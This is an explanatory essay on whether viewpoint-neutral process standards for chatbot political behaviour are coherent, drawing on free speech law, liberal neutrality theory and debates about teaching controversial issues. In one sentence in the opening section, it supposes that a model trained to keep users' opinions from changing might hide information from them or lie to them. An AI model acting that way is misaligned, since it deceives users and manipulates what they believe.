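# Whether Viewpoint-Neutral Process Standards for AI Political Behaviour Are Coherent

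## What a viewpoint-neutral process standard is

AI chatbot developers and some governments that buy their models want the models to treat politics neutrally. Most define neutrality by how a model handles political requests and leave open which conclusions it should reach. A rule of this kind is a process standard. It is viewpoint-neutral if a model that follows it never treats a request or position differently because of the political view it expresses. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such standards are coherent. A procedure for handling political questions may already contain substantive judgments (about what is true, good or just) on which political sides may differ.

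In a hypothetical example, three people use the same chatbot. Ana asks for a persuasive essay in favour of a higher national minimum wage, Ben asks for one against it, and Carla asks which side is right. Ana and Ben have made directed requests, meaning that each has named a side and wants help arguing for it. Carla hasn't named a side, so she gets the default response, which is the one a model gives when nobody has specified a side or format.

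To apply a process standard, an auditor compares the treatment each person received. Is Ben's essay as long as Ana's, and as well supported? Did only one of them get a warning that the evidence is mixed? Did Carla hear from both sides? The auditor can largely answer these questions without holding any opinion on the minimum wage. An outcome standard instead specifies the position an answer should take, such as the political centre, and the auditor measures how far the reply to Carla is from that position.

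Much research on chatbots has measured outcomes. Many researchers have given language models political quizzes, and Stray (2025) reports in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that the models mostly come out left-libertarian. OpenAI objects in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that such multiple-choice tests cover only a small part of everyday use. A quiz score becomes a standard when someone requires it to be zero. Another possible target is public opinion. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes OpinionQA, a tool that compares models' leanings with opinion polls, and its lead researcher, Shibani Santurkar, wants models to match the polls more closely.

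An outcome standard can also concern the user's opinions. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several chatbots made people of all political orientations up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. A developer could train a model until that effect disappeared. Stray thinks this would be a mistake, because the training would penalise every change of mind, including those caused by good arguments. The resulting model might hide information from users, or lie to them, to keep their opinions from changing.

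A more basic problem with targeting the political centre is that moderate views are a political position too, as Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. If the chatbot tells Carla that a modest rise in the minimum wage would be best, Ana and Ben may both disagree. A centrist could defend the standard by arguing that modest rises really are best, but that argument is part of the political debate over the minimum wage and gives Ana and Ben no reason to regard the chatbot as neutral between them.

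### The model in free speech law

The most developed account of viewpoint neutrality comes from US free speech law. American courts distinguish rules that restrict a subject from rules that restrict an opinion about it. Cleveland State University's *First Amendment*, a teaching text, illustrates the difference with two imaginary ordinances. The first bans all comment on the mayor's performance in office, whether favourable or critical. It is content-based because it restricts the whole topic. The second is viewpoint-based because it bans criticism of the mayor's performance but allows praise.

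The U.S. Supreme Court applied this distinction in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, while expressly allowing them to offer acceptance and support. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk therapy, sued, and eight of the nine justices agreed that the law, as Colorado applied it to her, discriminated by viewpoint. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in a concurring opinion that the First Amendment would apply in the identical way to the opposite law, one that barred therapy affirming a minor's orientation or identity. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy excerpted her opinion in *Justice Kagan's Arguments* (2026).

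Kagan's mirror applies to chatbots almost unchanged. An evaluator swaps the political side, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the treatment changes. Ana's and Ben's requests are paired prompts, meaning they differ only in political side. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an evaluation that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built from such pairs.

Courts officially distrust content-based rules as well, but in practice they let many of them stand. *Content Under Pressure* (2022), a systematic review of the case law, concludes that content discrimination often raises no constitutional problem as long as it is viewpoint-neutral. According to the UNC School of Government's *Responding to First Amendment Audits*, a restriction in some government-run spaces need only be viewpoint-neutral and reasonable given what the space is for. The chatbot equivalent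 would be a model that declines every request about the minimum wage. It would refuse both Ana and Ben, without singling out either view. Still, Ana wants the law to change and Ben doesn't, so the refusal may disadvantage her more. Kagan made a similar point in an earlier opinion, from 2015, noting that a ban on a whole subject can be viewpoint-neutral on its face and still favour one side of a public question.

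The line between content and viewpoint is also less settled than the mayor example suggests. Kelso (2019), in *Clarifying Viewpoint Discrimination in Free Speech Doctrine*, faults the Supreme Court for not explaining it as well as it could. The justices disagreed about it in *Chiles*, where Kagan wrote that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's dissent depended on "reimagining—and in that way collapsing" the distinction (Bloomberg Government, *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court’s Conversion Therapy Ruling*). Since judges with decades of precedent disagree about where viewpoint begins, AI developers shouldn't expect to find a ready-made definition.

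The Free Speech Clause does not require OpenAI or Anthropic to serve Ana and Ben alike, because both are private companies. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) that the Clause "constrains governmental actors and protects private actors." Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the usual definitions of neutrality address the state, but hold that the underlying principles apply to AI developers too. That is a moral claim and needs separate reasons, one of which might be the reach of a widely used chatbot.

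The analogy also fits Ana and Ben better than it fits Carla. Viewpoint neutrality limits what a government may do to other people's speech, but a government may take sides when it speaks for itself. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Viewpoint Discrimination* gives the example of Texas, which could refuse to issue a licence plate with the Confederate flag because the Supreme Court classed the plates as the state's own speech. Ana and Ben are using the chatbot to prepare their own speech, roughly as citizens use a public hall. Carla wants the chatbot itself to speak, and the rules for running a public hall give little guidance on how it should answer her.

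### Why developers prefer process standards

Developers hope that a process standard will spare them from deciding political disputes themselves. Stray asks which side the AI should otherwise favour on every issue and in every election worldwide. OpenAI gives a related reason in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the public document that describes how its models should behave. If the company trained its models to obey or disobey instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." That sentence concerns instructions of every kind, but a company would understandably be especially keen to avoid making such judgements about politics.

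The resulting rules put the user's request first. OpenAI makes objectivity the default, and only an explicit instruction can override it. Ana's one-sided essay is legitimate because she asked for it, while the default governs the reply to Carla, who gave no such instruction. OpenAI kept this arrangement when it rewrote the document in October 2026. Users may still ask outright for a particular viewpoint, but the model may not adopt one by guessing what they would like, as 林 (2026) reported for a Taiwanese news site in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and judged them philosophically similar. He quotes a new passage warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment."

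There are also practical reasons to adopt a process standard. An auditor can check one by comparing replies, without deciding which answer is right on the minimum wage or abortion. Fortune (2025) described complaints about bias as a possible high-profile business risk for AI companies, which also have to satisfy the Trump administration's neutrality rules for AI that the government buys.

This hope may still be unrealistic. OpenAI concedes in its essay that what it means for a model to be "helpful and safe" is a product of "inherently value-laden decision-making." Anthropic writes that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it. A developer can take no position on the minimum wage and still have made many other judgments, such as which questions deserve two answers and what makes two essays equally good.

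### Four criteria

Developers and researchers have proposed four main criteria for a neutral process.

*Balance* means giving opposing positions comparable space, quality and seriousness. Ben's essay should be as thorough and committed as Ana's, and the reply to Carla should not give one side three paragraphs of evidence and the other a single line.

*Refusal symmetry* means declining comparable requests from opposing sides equally often, or by the same rule. A chatbot fails this standard if it writes Ana's essay but tells Ben, who is from the opposing side, that it stays out of politics. Refusing both of them would pass.

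*Exposure diversity* is the range of viewpoints or sources a user encounters. Carla does well by this measure if she also hears about positions that neither Ana nor Ben holds, such as replacing the minimum wage with wage subsidies.

*User-autonomy preservation* means leaving users in control of what they ask for and how they form their political views. Ana gets the essay she wanted without a lecture, and Carla gets material to reason with and is not covertly pushed towards a conclusion.

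The criteria conflict even in this small case. Ana asked for one side, so a chatbot that adds a section of counterarguments to her essay shows her a wider range of views but overrides her request.

### Three senses of "coherent"

People who call neutrality standards incoherent tend to mean one of several things, and a reply to one complaint often doesn't answer the others. It helps to ask three separate questions about each criterion.

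1. Can someone state the criterion, and justify it, without presupposing that one political side is right?
2. Does it give a definite verdict in ordinary cases?
3. Can a model meet it together with the other criteria?

A televised debate shows that a standard can be neutral without being specific enough to apply, and vice versa. If the moderator's only rule is to be fair to both candidates, supporters of either one could accept it, but it would not help her decide when to switch off a microphone. If she must instead interrupt anyone who disputes the governing party's economic figures, she knows exactly what to do, but the rule favours the government. Equal speaking time, measured by stopwatch, looks better than either rule because it names no side and anyone with a watch can check it.

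Now suppose the broadcaster adds a right of reply, which gives a candidate thirty extra seconds to answer each personal accusation. This rule also names no side, and it is nearly as easy to apply. But if the first candidate makes five accusations and the second makes one, the second gets two and a half minutes of replies and the first gets thirty seconds, so the moderator can't both honour the replies and keep the times equal. The two rules don't conflict in a debate where the candidates accuse each other equally often. Whether criteria are compatible can therefore depend on which cases arise as well as on how the criteria are worded.

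The stopwatch rule also has a weakness, because its justification depends on who gets equal time. If the broadcaster invited only the two largest parties, supporters of a third will object that it made the important decision before the timing began. A rule can contain no partisan words and still rest on a choice that one side has good reason to dispute.

How serious a failure is depends on which question the criterion fails. A criterion that presupposes a side is not viewpoint-neutral. A criterion that yields no definite verdict may be neutral on paper, but whoever applies it has to supply the verdict, and free speech law has many examples of the result. Cincinnati long let private groups leave displays overnight on its central square. After a Jewish congregation and the Ku Klux Klan each asked to do the same, the city banned all overnight displays except those it sponsored or co-sponsored.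 The new ordinance mentioned no viewpoint but, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia explains, it let officials keep welcoming the Kiwanis Club and an Oktoberfest committee while excluding groups whose message they disliked. A federal appeals court struck it down in 1993.

Criteria that conflict can still be worth having, because a developer can choose among them or rank them. But the developer needs a reason for the ranking, and if only one political side could accept that reason, the standard as a whole is not viewpoint-neutral, even if every criterion is.

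## Neutral reasons, neutral treatment and neutral effects

Political philosophers have argued for decades about whether a state can be neutral. They usually mean neutral between conceptions of the good, which are views about what makes a life worth living, such as a religious faith or a devotion to art. Most don't ask the state to be neutral about justice as well. Ana and Ben disagree about a law, so their dispute is largely about justice. Someone could accept every argument for keeping the state out of religion and still see no reason for a chatbot to stay neutral on the minimum wage. Philosophers also dispute this distinction. At a conference that Mandle (2008) summarised in *Liberal Neutrality Conference*, Richard Arneson asked why disagreement about the good should call for neutrality if disagreement about the right does not. Either way, the philosophers' definitions apply to chatbots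 better than their arguments do.

The definitions differ in which part of a decision they examine. Alan Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) divides a state's decision into three parts: its intentions, the policy it adopts, and the effects it can expect the policy to have. Any of the three could be neutral.

### Intentions and effects

Neutrality of intentions has two versions. A state breaches *neutrality of aim* when it adopts a policy to make some conception of the good more or less successful. It breaches *neutrality of justification* when its fundamental reason for the policy involves a judgment about that conception's value. Suppose a government funds churches to increase attendance because it believes churchgoers commit fewer crimes. The policy breaches neutrality of aim, since the government wants one way of life to gain followers, but it is neutral in justification because the fundamental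 reason is to reduce crime, not the merits of the faith.

Patten finds neutrality of intentions too permissive. In his example, legislators don't know whether the majority religion is true, but they make it official because they expect citizens to respect a state associated with it. Their intentions are neutral, yet the policy prefers one religion. Mandle reports a similar case from Anthony Appiah, in which a ban on turbans is meant to protect Sikhs from bigots who attack them for wearing turbans. Anyone can accept preventing assault as a reason for the ban, but the burden falls on Sikhs.

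Some neutralists accept this. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *a political liberal interpretation of liberal neutrality* (2012) allows laws to treat people differently as long as the state can justify those laws publicly. Someone then has to say which reasons are neutral. Peter de Marneffe told the same conference that he had a list of twelve kinds of non-neutral reason but could find no morally relevant property they all shared. One was that an activity would displease God. He still thought that none of the twelve could justify a coercive law. A developer could likewise ban a list of partisan reasons without a theory of partisanship, though it would have to defend each item separately.

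A policy violates *neutrality of effects* if it makes one conception of the good more or less successful, relative to some baseline, and other policies don't do the same for its rivals. Success can mean attracting followers or being easy to live by. Patten objects that almost no policy meets this standard. When a state protects basic liberties, people can leave dull or unpopular ways of life, which then do worse than they would in a society that kept people from leaving. Liberals don't think they owe those ways of life any compensation. Likewise, if a chatbot wrote Ana and Ben equally good essays and readers found Ana's more convincing, it would have to make hers worse to be neutral in its effects.

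### Neutral treatment

Patten's alternative, *neutrality of treatment*, applies to the policy itself. A state violates it when its policies are more accommodating of some conceptions of the good than of others. The standard concerns the state's inputs, not the outputs. For example, a philanthropist choosing between two worthy projects can give them equal sums or divide the money so that they end up as equally successful as possible. Neutral treatment corresponds to giving equal sums.

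Suppose a state taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and the goods used in another at 25%. It has treated the two ways of life unequally, even if it has no opinion about either and the tax changes nobody's habits. A town that opens a field to any team sport treats softball and cricket alike. The town is still neutral in Patten's sense if it has too few cricketers for a game and only the softball players benefit.

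He describes three strategies for treating people equally. A state can withdraw, leaving people to make their own choices under general rules. It can provide things that nearly everyone values, such as a fire service. Or it can give each group something suited to it, as a town does when it builds both a skateboard park and a swimming pool. A chatbot that declines all political requests roughly follows the first strategy, while one that writes different essays for Ana and Ben is closer to the third.

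Patten defends equal treatment on the grounds that people should have a fair opportunity for self-determination, meaning the pursuit of the conception of the good they actually hold. A special tax on lacrosse would be unfair even if it funded schools, because only lacrosse players would pay for something that everyone should share in funding. He doesn't claim that the value of self-determination is neutral, and he calls neutrality a "downstream" value, meaning that it can follow from commitments that aren't neutral. For instance, the United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to remain friends with Sweden.

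So Patten's liberal foundations are not an objection to his argument, but they do limit his conclusion. The state owes no neutrality to a way of life that is hostile to other people's self-determination, and other important values can outweigh the reason to be neutral. He also concedes that his argument depends on a wider theory of justice, in which people are entitled to fair shares of resources but not to equal success. Someone who rejects that theory could insist that the town help the cricketers.

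### Neutral towards whom, and about what

None of these definitions makes sense until someone specifies the parties. Gerald Gaus (2009), in *The Moral Foundations of Liberal Neutrality*, treats neutrality as a relation, so an act can be neutral only towards certain people about certain disputes. Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality* also holds that neutrality between persons is what matters, rather than neutral views, aims or effects.

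"Neutral" is then like "nearby", which means little until the speaker says near what. A chatbot that writes both essays is neutral between Ana and Ben on the minimum wage. Ana's neighbour thinks that chatbots should keep out of politics, and on that question the chatbot isn't neutral between him and Ana, because it has acted on her view. These judgements are consistent, because the same act can be neutral between one pair of people and not between another.

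This matters because critics often argue that neutrality is incoherent by finding somebody towards whom a supposedly neutral act is partial. That shows only that no act is neutral towards everyone about everything. To show incoherence, a critic would need an act that is both neutral and partial towards the same people, about the same dispute and in the same sense. Under the relational definition, a developer that advertises a "neutral" model without saying between whom has made an incomplete claim, and completing it may be controversial. For example, at the 2008 conference Steven Wall defended neutrality among good ways of life but not between good and bad ones, so he would need a way to tell them apart.

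### Helping, hindering and baselines

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which Iwasa (2010) discusses in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, defines neutrality strictly. A person is neutral only if she can affect the parties' fortunes, helps or hinders them equally, and does so because the effect is equal. Raz calls this principled neutrality, and he calls it by-product neutrality if the equality is an accident. An audit with paired prompts compares responses, not the reasons behind them, so on its own it can establish at most by-product neutrality.

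Raz also separates a person's chances of realising the ideal she already has from how likely she is to adopt one ideal over another. Ana and Ben already have views, whereas the reply to Carla may affect which view she adopts. Wojciech Sadurski, a critic of Raz, thinks that liberals can be neutral about people's chances, but that neutrality about which ideals people adopt is an impossible and unnecessary burden. If he is right, directed requests should be easier to handle neutrally than default responses.

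Whether helping neither side is neutral depends on whether not helping counts as hindering. Raz considers Uruguay during a war between Somalia and Ethiopia, when it had no commercial or other relations with either country. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied a commodity that one side lacked and the other had in plenty. Most people would say that Uruguay broke its neutrality if it began supplying one army with useful materials after the fighting started. But if withholding the commodity counted as hindering the side that lacked it, Uruguay would have had to start deliveries to stay neutral. The ordinary view therefore distinguishes not helping from hindering. Hindering a party means leaving it worse off than it would otherwise have been, so judging whether someone has hindered it requires a baseline for comparison.

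The verdict can change with the baseline. Suppose a teacher marks political essays out of ten. Without a chatbot's help, Ana would get 4 and Ben, whose employer has a press office, would get 7. With its help, each would get 8. Last month the chatbot wrote political essays for anyone who asked, and the developer is now considering whether it should refuse all such requests.

| The chatbot now | Compared with having no chatbot | Compared with last month |
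|---|---|---|
| Refuses both | Ana 0, Ben 0 | Ana −4, Ben −1 |
| Writes for both | Ana +4, Ben +1 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |

Refusing both Ana and Ben is neutral in its effects compared with a world without the chatbot, but partial compared with last month, because Ana loses four marks and Ben loses one. Writing for both is partial by the first comparison and neutral by the second. In both rows, the chatbot treats Ana and Ben the same.

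Sadurski proposes looking at what the parties could reasonably expect. Somalia and Ethiopia went to war with expectations about their foreign suppliers, and Uruguay wasn't one of those suppliers, so it hindered neither side by staying out. Iwasa replies that people in the same circumstances can rationally expect different things because their assumptions differ. Ana may expect help because she got it last month, while Ben may expect none because the terms of service allow the developer to withdraw it. Expectations probably settle some cases, particularly where a developer has made a public promise, but not all.

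A more sweeping argument is that there are always several baselines, that they lead to conflicting judgments, and that there are "no rational grounds to prefer one to the others." Iwasa attributes this argument to Raz, but the quoted sentence only reports what an argument "claims", so Raz may not endorse it. The argument also depends on there being no rational grounds for choosing a baseline. Lister (2015), in *Neutrality as a Basis for Minority Cultural Rights*, points out that every policy has unequal effects compared with some alternative. Laws against assault help the weak more than the strong compared with having no such laws, but that doesn't make them partial. Finding a baseline on which a policy looks partial proves little until someone shows that that baseline is appropriate.

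Ana's supporters might say that last month is the appropriate baseline because she has no press office. Raz would probably call that an argument about fairness. He discusses a father whose two children ask him to intervene in their quarrel. If the father refuses, or helps both equally, the older and stronger child will win. Raz accepts that the father may be neutral in staying out, but considers it unfair to the weaker child, and concludes that neutrality and fairness are different. Patten, who bases neutrality on fairness, can't separate them so sharply. A developer that helps Ana more because she has fewer resources may be right to do so, but it isn't neutral on Raz's definition.

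A neutrality standard also has to specify which kinds of help count. Raz distinguishes *comprehensive* neutrality, which covers everything relevant to a conflict, from *narrow* neutrality, which covers only what the parties wouldn't want if they weren't in conflict. A country can be narrowly neutral while it continues to sell food to one army, but not if it sells that army weapons. Raz thinks the pursuit of a good life involves everything a person does, so the state would have to be comprehensively neutral. Sadurski answers that many conflicts are fairly local, and he seems right about most chatbot cases. A union treasurer may use the chatbot for spreadsheets, which indirectly helps the campaign for a higher minimum wage, but few employers would demand equal help with their own spreadsheets.

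Neutrality also comes in degrees. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) quotes Raz's remark that it "can be a matter of degree". Raz also titled one section of *The Morality of Freedom* "The Impossibility of Strict Political Neutrality". Measured against last month's marks, a policy that took two marks from Ana and one from Ben would be closer to neutral than the refusal in the table. A developer can therefore compare how neutral two versions of a model are, even if perfect neutrality is impossible.

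But more neutral isn't always better. Iwasa imagines three citizens who want −4, 1 and 6 units of some good. No quantity is equally far from all three, and supplying the average, 1, gives one citizen exactly what he wants. If the state supplies 1,000 units instead, it misses what they want by 1,004, 999 and 994 units. Those distances are nearly equal in proportion, so the state is closer to neutrality, but everybody is dissatisfied. A chatbot that gives every political question the same useless answer is neutral in much the same way.

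### Can neutral treatment stand alone?

Patten's complaint about neutral intentions also applies to his own proposal. Suppose a developer gives both sides 200 words because it wants Ana's side to win and has found that her case does better in short essays. The policy treats Ana and Ben equally, so neutrality of treatment doesn't rule it out, just as neutrality of justification didn't rule out the official religion.

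His complaint about neutral effects is also hard to avoid. Patten defines an accommodating policy as one that can be expected to help a conception of the good succeed, and he acknowledges that neutral treatment would be no different from neutral effects if people could compare policies only by their results. He replies that money, tax rates and permission to use a field can all be measured independently of results. So can an essay's length, but its quality is harder to measure that way, because part of what makes a persuasive essay good is that it tends to persuade.

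In his 2014 book *Equal Recognition*, Patten added the phrase "relative to an appropriate baseline" to his definition. The baseline he favours is the set of policies that gives everyone a fair opportunity for self-determination, which is also the value he uses to justify neutrality. Lister asks whether neutrality then adds anything to that value, and answers that it does, because the baseline can itself favour some people. For example, citizens need political liberties, but courts and parliaments have to operate in a small number of languages, and whichever ones the state picks will suit some citizens better than others.

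Lister considers two ways to measure equal accommodation. The first is to keep policy equally distant from what each group wants. He rejects this as the main test because some groups oppose religious freedom or gender equality, and the state shouldn't meet them halfway. The second is to treat people as equals in substance, which may require giving them unequal amounts. If a philanthropist gives the same sum to a school in a rich neighbourhood and a school in a poor one, the poor school's parents could deny that this is equal treatment. Deciding whether they are right requires a theory of justice, and each political side may have its own.

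Part of this can be answered. Lister observes that if neutral reasons are compatible with an official religion, that may show they are insufficient, but not that they are unnecessary. A developer could require both equal treatment and reasons, including reasons for choosing a baseline, that don't depend on one side being right. This combined test catches the 200-word trick. It also stops a developer from adopting its own politics as the baseline and calling everything measured from there equal. Lister suggests a reading of Patten on which reasons have to be acceptable only to people who already accept fair opportunity for self-determination. That is much easier to achieve than acceptability to everyone, but people outside that group can still correctly call the result partial.

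### What Rawls claimed

The same distinctions help assess a claim about John Rawls, whose *Political Liberalism* (1993) is central to this debate. Dai and Xiao write that Rawls thought neutrality of procedure, aim and effect "could not be jointly satisfied." If so, he found a conflict within the concept of neutrality.

According to Rudisill, in *The Neutrality of the State and Its Justification In Rawls and Mill*, Rawls considers a procedure neutral if its justification appeals to no values at all, or only to values shared by everyone whose interests it affects. A policy has a neutral aim if the reasons for it don't include promoting a particular comprehensive doctrine, meaning a whole religious, philosophical or moral outlook. Rudisill reads Rawls as claiming both kinds of neutrality for his theory. Klosko, in *Rawls's Public Reason and American Society*, instead reports, citing pages 191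 to 194, that Rawls claimed neutrality of aim but not of procedure or effect. The dispute may depend on how widely people must share a value before it counts as neutral. Rudisill himself describes a strict Calvinist who considers obedience to God the only human good and would reject the political values Rawls relies on.

Neither scholar reports Rawls as arguing that the three kinds of neutrality conflict. The words that Dai and Xiao quote from him, such as "undoubtedly impossible", are about effects alone. If neutral effects are impossible, they can't be combined with a neutral procedure and a neutral aim, but that doesn't show that the procedure and the aim conflict with each other. Dai and Xiao compare the case to theorems about algorithmic fairness, under which a model can meet certain measures separately but not together, except in special conditions. Rawls seems to have made the simpler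 point that institutions inevitably influence which doctrines gain followers, and that trying to prevent this is futile.

### The four criteria

Each of the four criteria for chatbots combines these senses of neutrality differently. Balance is mainly neutrality of treatment, so a chatbot doesn't breach it just because one side's essay convinces more readers. An auditor who required both essays to be equally persuasive would be asking for neutral effects.

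The two versions of refusal symmetry are neutral in different senses. Applying the same rule to both sides is neutrality of treatment, like opening the field to every sport. Refusing both sides equally often is closer to neutrality of effects, because the refusal rate depends on what people ask for as well as on the rule. If one side asks more often for things the rule forbids, it will be refused more often even when the rule is applied equally.

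Exposure diversity concerns effects, so equal treatment doesn't guarantee it. The chatbot may write Ben's essay on request, but Ana will never see it if she only asks for her own. Exposure diversity doesn't require every view to be equally successful, so it avoids Patten's main complaint about neutral effects.

User-autonomy preservation comes closest to neutrality of aim, since it forbids the chatbot to steer users towards a conclusion. It also partly resembles self-determination, the value Patten uses to justify neutrality. As Lister notes, Patten's self-determination means being able to fulfil the conception of the good that one happens to have, and gives no special importance to reflecting on it or revising it. That fits the part of the criterion that leaves Ana in control of what she asks for, and supports giving her the essay without comment. But the criterion also protects how she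 forms her views, and asking whether she'd like to see Ben's argument too might serve that purpose better.

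## Deciding which questions are contested

If Carla asks whether the Earth is flat, a neutral chatbot should tell her that it isn't. Balance doesn't require it to give the flat-earth view equal space, and stating the fact doesn't interfere with her autonomy. A one-word answer would be much harder to defend if she had asked whether abortion is wrong. All four criteria therefore depend on first deciding which questions are contested, where the model should present several answers, and which are settled, where it should give only one.

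A developer who treats a settled question as contested produces false balance, in which a baseless claim looks like a serious one. The opposite error, treating a contested question as settled, makes the model take a side while it seems to be reporting a fact.

### Three tests

A question is settled under an *expert consensus* test when the people who study it largely agree on the answer. It is contested under a *public disagreement* test when enough people disagree about it, whatever their reasons. A third test comes from the philosophy of education. Schoolteachers face much the same choice as chatbot developers, since they can teach one answer as correct or present several and let pupils decide.

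Robert Dearden, a British philosopher, proposed the third test in *Controversial Issues and the Curriculum* (1981). He held that a question is controversial if people can hold contrary views about it without those views being contrary to reason. He used "reason" to mean the knowledge and standards of evidence publicly available at the time, so a controversial question can later become settled.

Dearden objected that the public disagreement test would let people make any question controversial by asserting the opposite of the accepted view, however weak their grounds. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades publicly disputing that smoking causes cancer. Under the test, the more people they persuaded, the stronger the case would have been for teaching both sides.

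Michael Hand defended Dearden's test in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008) and called it the epistemic criterion. He argued that a central aim of schools is to teach children to think rationally, which means fitting their beliefs to evidence and argument. A teacher works against that aim by presenting a well-supported answer as one opinion among several.

Hand also applies the test to morality. In a 2007 article he argued that schools shouldn't teach the morality of homosexuality as a controversial issue, because the arguments that it is wrong fail. Many religious believers would deny that those arguments fail. Somebody has to judge which views are contrary to reason, and political sides may disagree about that as strongly as they do about the moral questions themselves.

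Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy give more weight to politics in *The Political Classroom* (2015). They say teachers should treat a policy question as open if it is being disputed in public, for instance on ballots, in the courts or in party platforms. Bryan Warnick and D. Spencer Smith, in *The Controversy over Controversies* (2014), doubt that teachers must choose between promoting one answer and promoting none. They recommend "soft-directive" teaching, in which a teacher argues for a conclusion, presents the opposing case and leaves pupils free to disagree. A chatbot could do something similar by telling Carla which answer most of the evidence supports and then giving her the best objections to it.

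Hand's argument only partly applies to chatbots. Schools have a public mandate to shape how children reason, whereas nobody has given OpenAI that authority over adults. But adults who ask a factual question usually want the correct answer, and a developer can appeal to that wish without claiming a duty to educate them.

### Three cases

The expert and epistemic tests usually agree about simple facts. All three tests can come apart once a question has some connection to politics.

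| Question | Expert consensus | Public disagreement | Epistemic criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the climate warming because of human activity? | Settled | Contested | Settled |
| Should governments tax carbon? | Partly settled, among economists | Contested | Contested |
| Is the United States systemically racist? | Depends on the experts and the definition | Contested | Depends on the definition and the judge |

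The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for the UN's member governments, concluded in 2021 that human influence has unequivocally warmed the planet. But in surveys by Yale and George Mason universities, only around six in ten Americans have attributed the warming mostly to human activity, and more than a quarter to natural changes. A model that followed the public test would present both answers in the United States. In a country where only 3% of people had doubts, it would presumably state the human cause as fact, although the evidence is the same in both places.

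The carbon tax case shows that the expert test can treat a policy as settled when people still disagree about values. More than 3,500 American economists signed a statement, first published in 2019, that called a carbon tax the most cost-effective way to cut emissions at the necessary scale. A developer could take that as a consensus and have its model recommend the tax. But economists' expertise covers the tax's cost and its effect on emissions. Someone could accept all their estimates and still oppose the tax because rural drivers would pay more, or because she thinks the present generation owes less to future ones. Her view isn't contrary to reason, so the policy is contested on Dearden's test even if much of the economics is settled.

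The third question is harder because the American left and right disagree about whether it is settled, as well as about its answer. Many people on the left regard systemic racism as an established fact that a truthful model should report, while many on the right regard it as an ideological concept that a neutral model shouldn't assume.

Some of the evidence on systemic racism is fairly clear. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to large companies. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names about two percentage points less often than applicants with distinctively white names. This finding supports the claim that systemic racism exists if the term means that the ordinary workings of institutions leave Black people worse off, but it doesn't show that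 institutions exist to keep Black people down, which is another definition of the term. Each side tends to prefer the definition that favours its answer, and a consensus of sociologists wouldn't settle the question for people who think sociology leans left.

The public test has the advantage of not presupposing a side, since a pollster can apply it without holding any view on racism. It also gives a definite result once somebody has picked a population and a threshold. But it classifies nearly every political question as contested, including factual ones, and it rewards whoever can spread the most doubt.

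A developer could combine the tests by splitting questions into factual and policy parts. It would judge the factual parts by the evidence and treat the policy parts as open while they are actively debated in politics, roughly as Hess and McAvoy suggest. The model would then state that humans are warming the climate and present several views on the tax. Splitting also helps with questions about systemic racism, since the model can report the hiring study's findings as fact and then explain the competing definitions. But this answer won't satisfy someone who thinks the correct definition is obvious, and the developer still has to choose which findings to report.

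### Sorting prompts by type

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) try to turn such decisions into a procedure. Most of them work at Forum AI, which evaluates AI models. They interviewed senior experts in fields such as journalism, law and intelligence analysis, who converged on a flowchart for judging whether a chatbot's reply is neutral. The flowchart begins by classifying the prompt, because the experts thought neutrality is a property of the prompt and reply together.

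Prompt types include factual, directed, loaded, normative and open-ended, and each has its own standard. Ana's request for an essay is directed, so the model is neutral if it argues her side and fails if it refuses. Carla's question about the minimum wage is normative, so the model should present the issue in a balanced way without steering her. A loaded prompt contains a false premise or pejorative wording, and the model should correct the premise without overcorrecting. The model may give a "nuanced" answer to an open-ended question only if the content is complex, because talk of nuance can also disguise a one-sided reply. The rules also forbid treating claims with weak evidence as equivalent to claims with strong evidence.

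Two experts who independently applied the standards to about 160 replies agreed fairly well on whether each reply was neutral. Their agreement was 0.72, above the target of 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The uncertainty range was 0.60 to 0.83, so the true figure could be below the target. An automated judge scored 0.86 out of 1 at reproducing the experts' final verdicts. When a reply failed, the experts agreed less about whether it leaned left or right (0.65).

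These results show that people can apply the flowchart with reasonable consistency, which is an improvement on telling a model to "be balanced." But two raters with the same instructions can agree on a mistake. The agreement figure also measures only their final verdicts on replies, not how often they put a prompt in the same category.

A prompt's type also doesn't show whether its question is settled or contested. Hardly anybody wants a balanced reply to the normative question "Should governments permit slavery?", while economists disagree about the factual question "Does a higher minimum wage reduce employment?" Loaded prompts raise the problem most directly. If a user asks how systemic racism keeps Black families poor, a judge who thinks systemic racism is a myth will want the model to correct the premise, while one who considers it established will want the model to answer.

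When reasonable experts disagree deeply, Goldfarb and colleagues refer the case to a larger group, which decides by majority vote if it can't reach agreement. The vote is on how to label a reply, but it can also determine which premises a model has to correct. Under Dearden's test, deep disagreement among reasonable people would usually be a reason to treat the question as contested. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a single label may hide meaningful ambiguity, and that a different panel of equally qualified experts might set different standards. They plan to record such ambiguity in future instead of resolving it.

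### Truth-seeking and neutrality in government contracts

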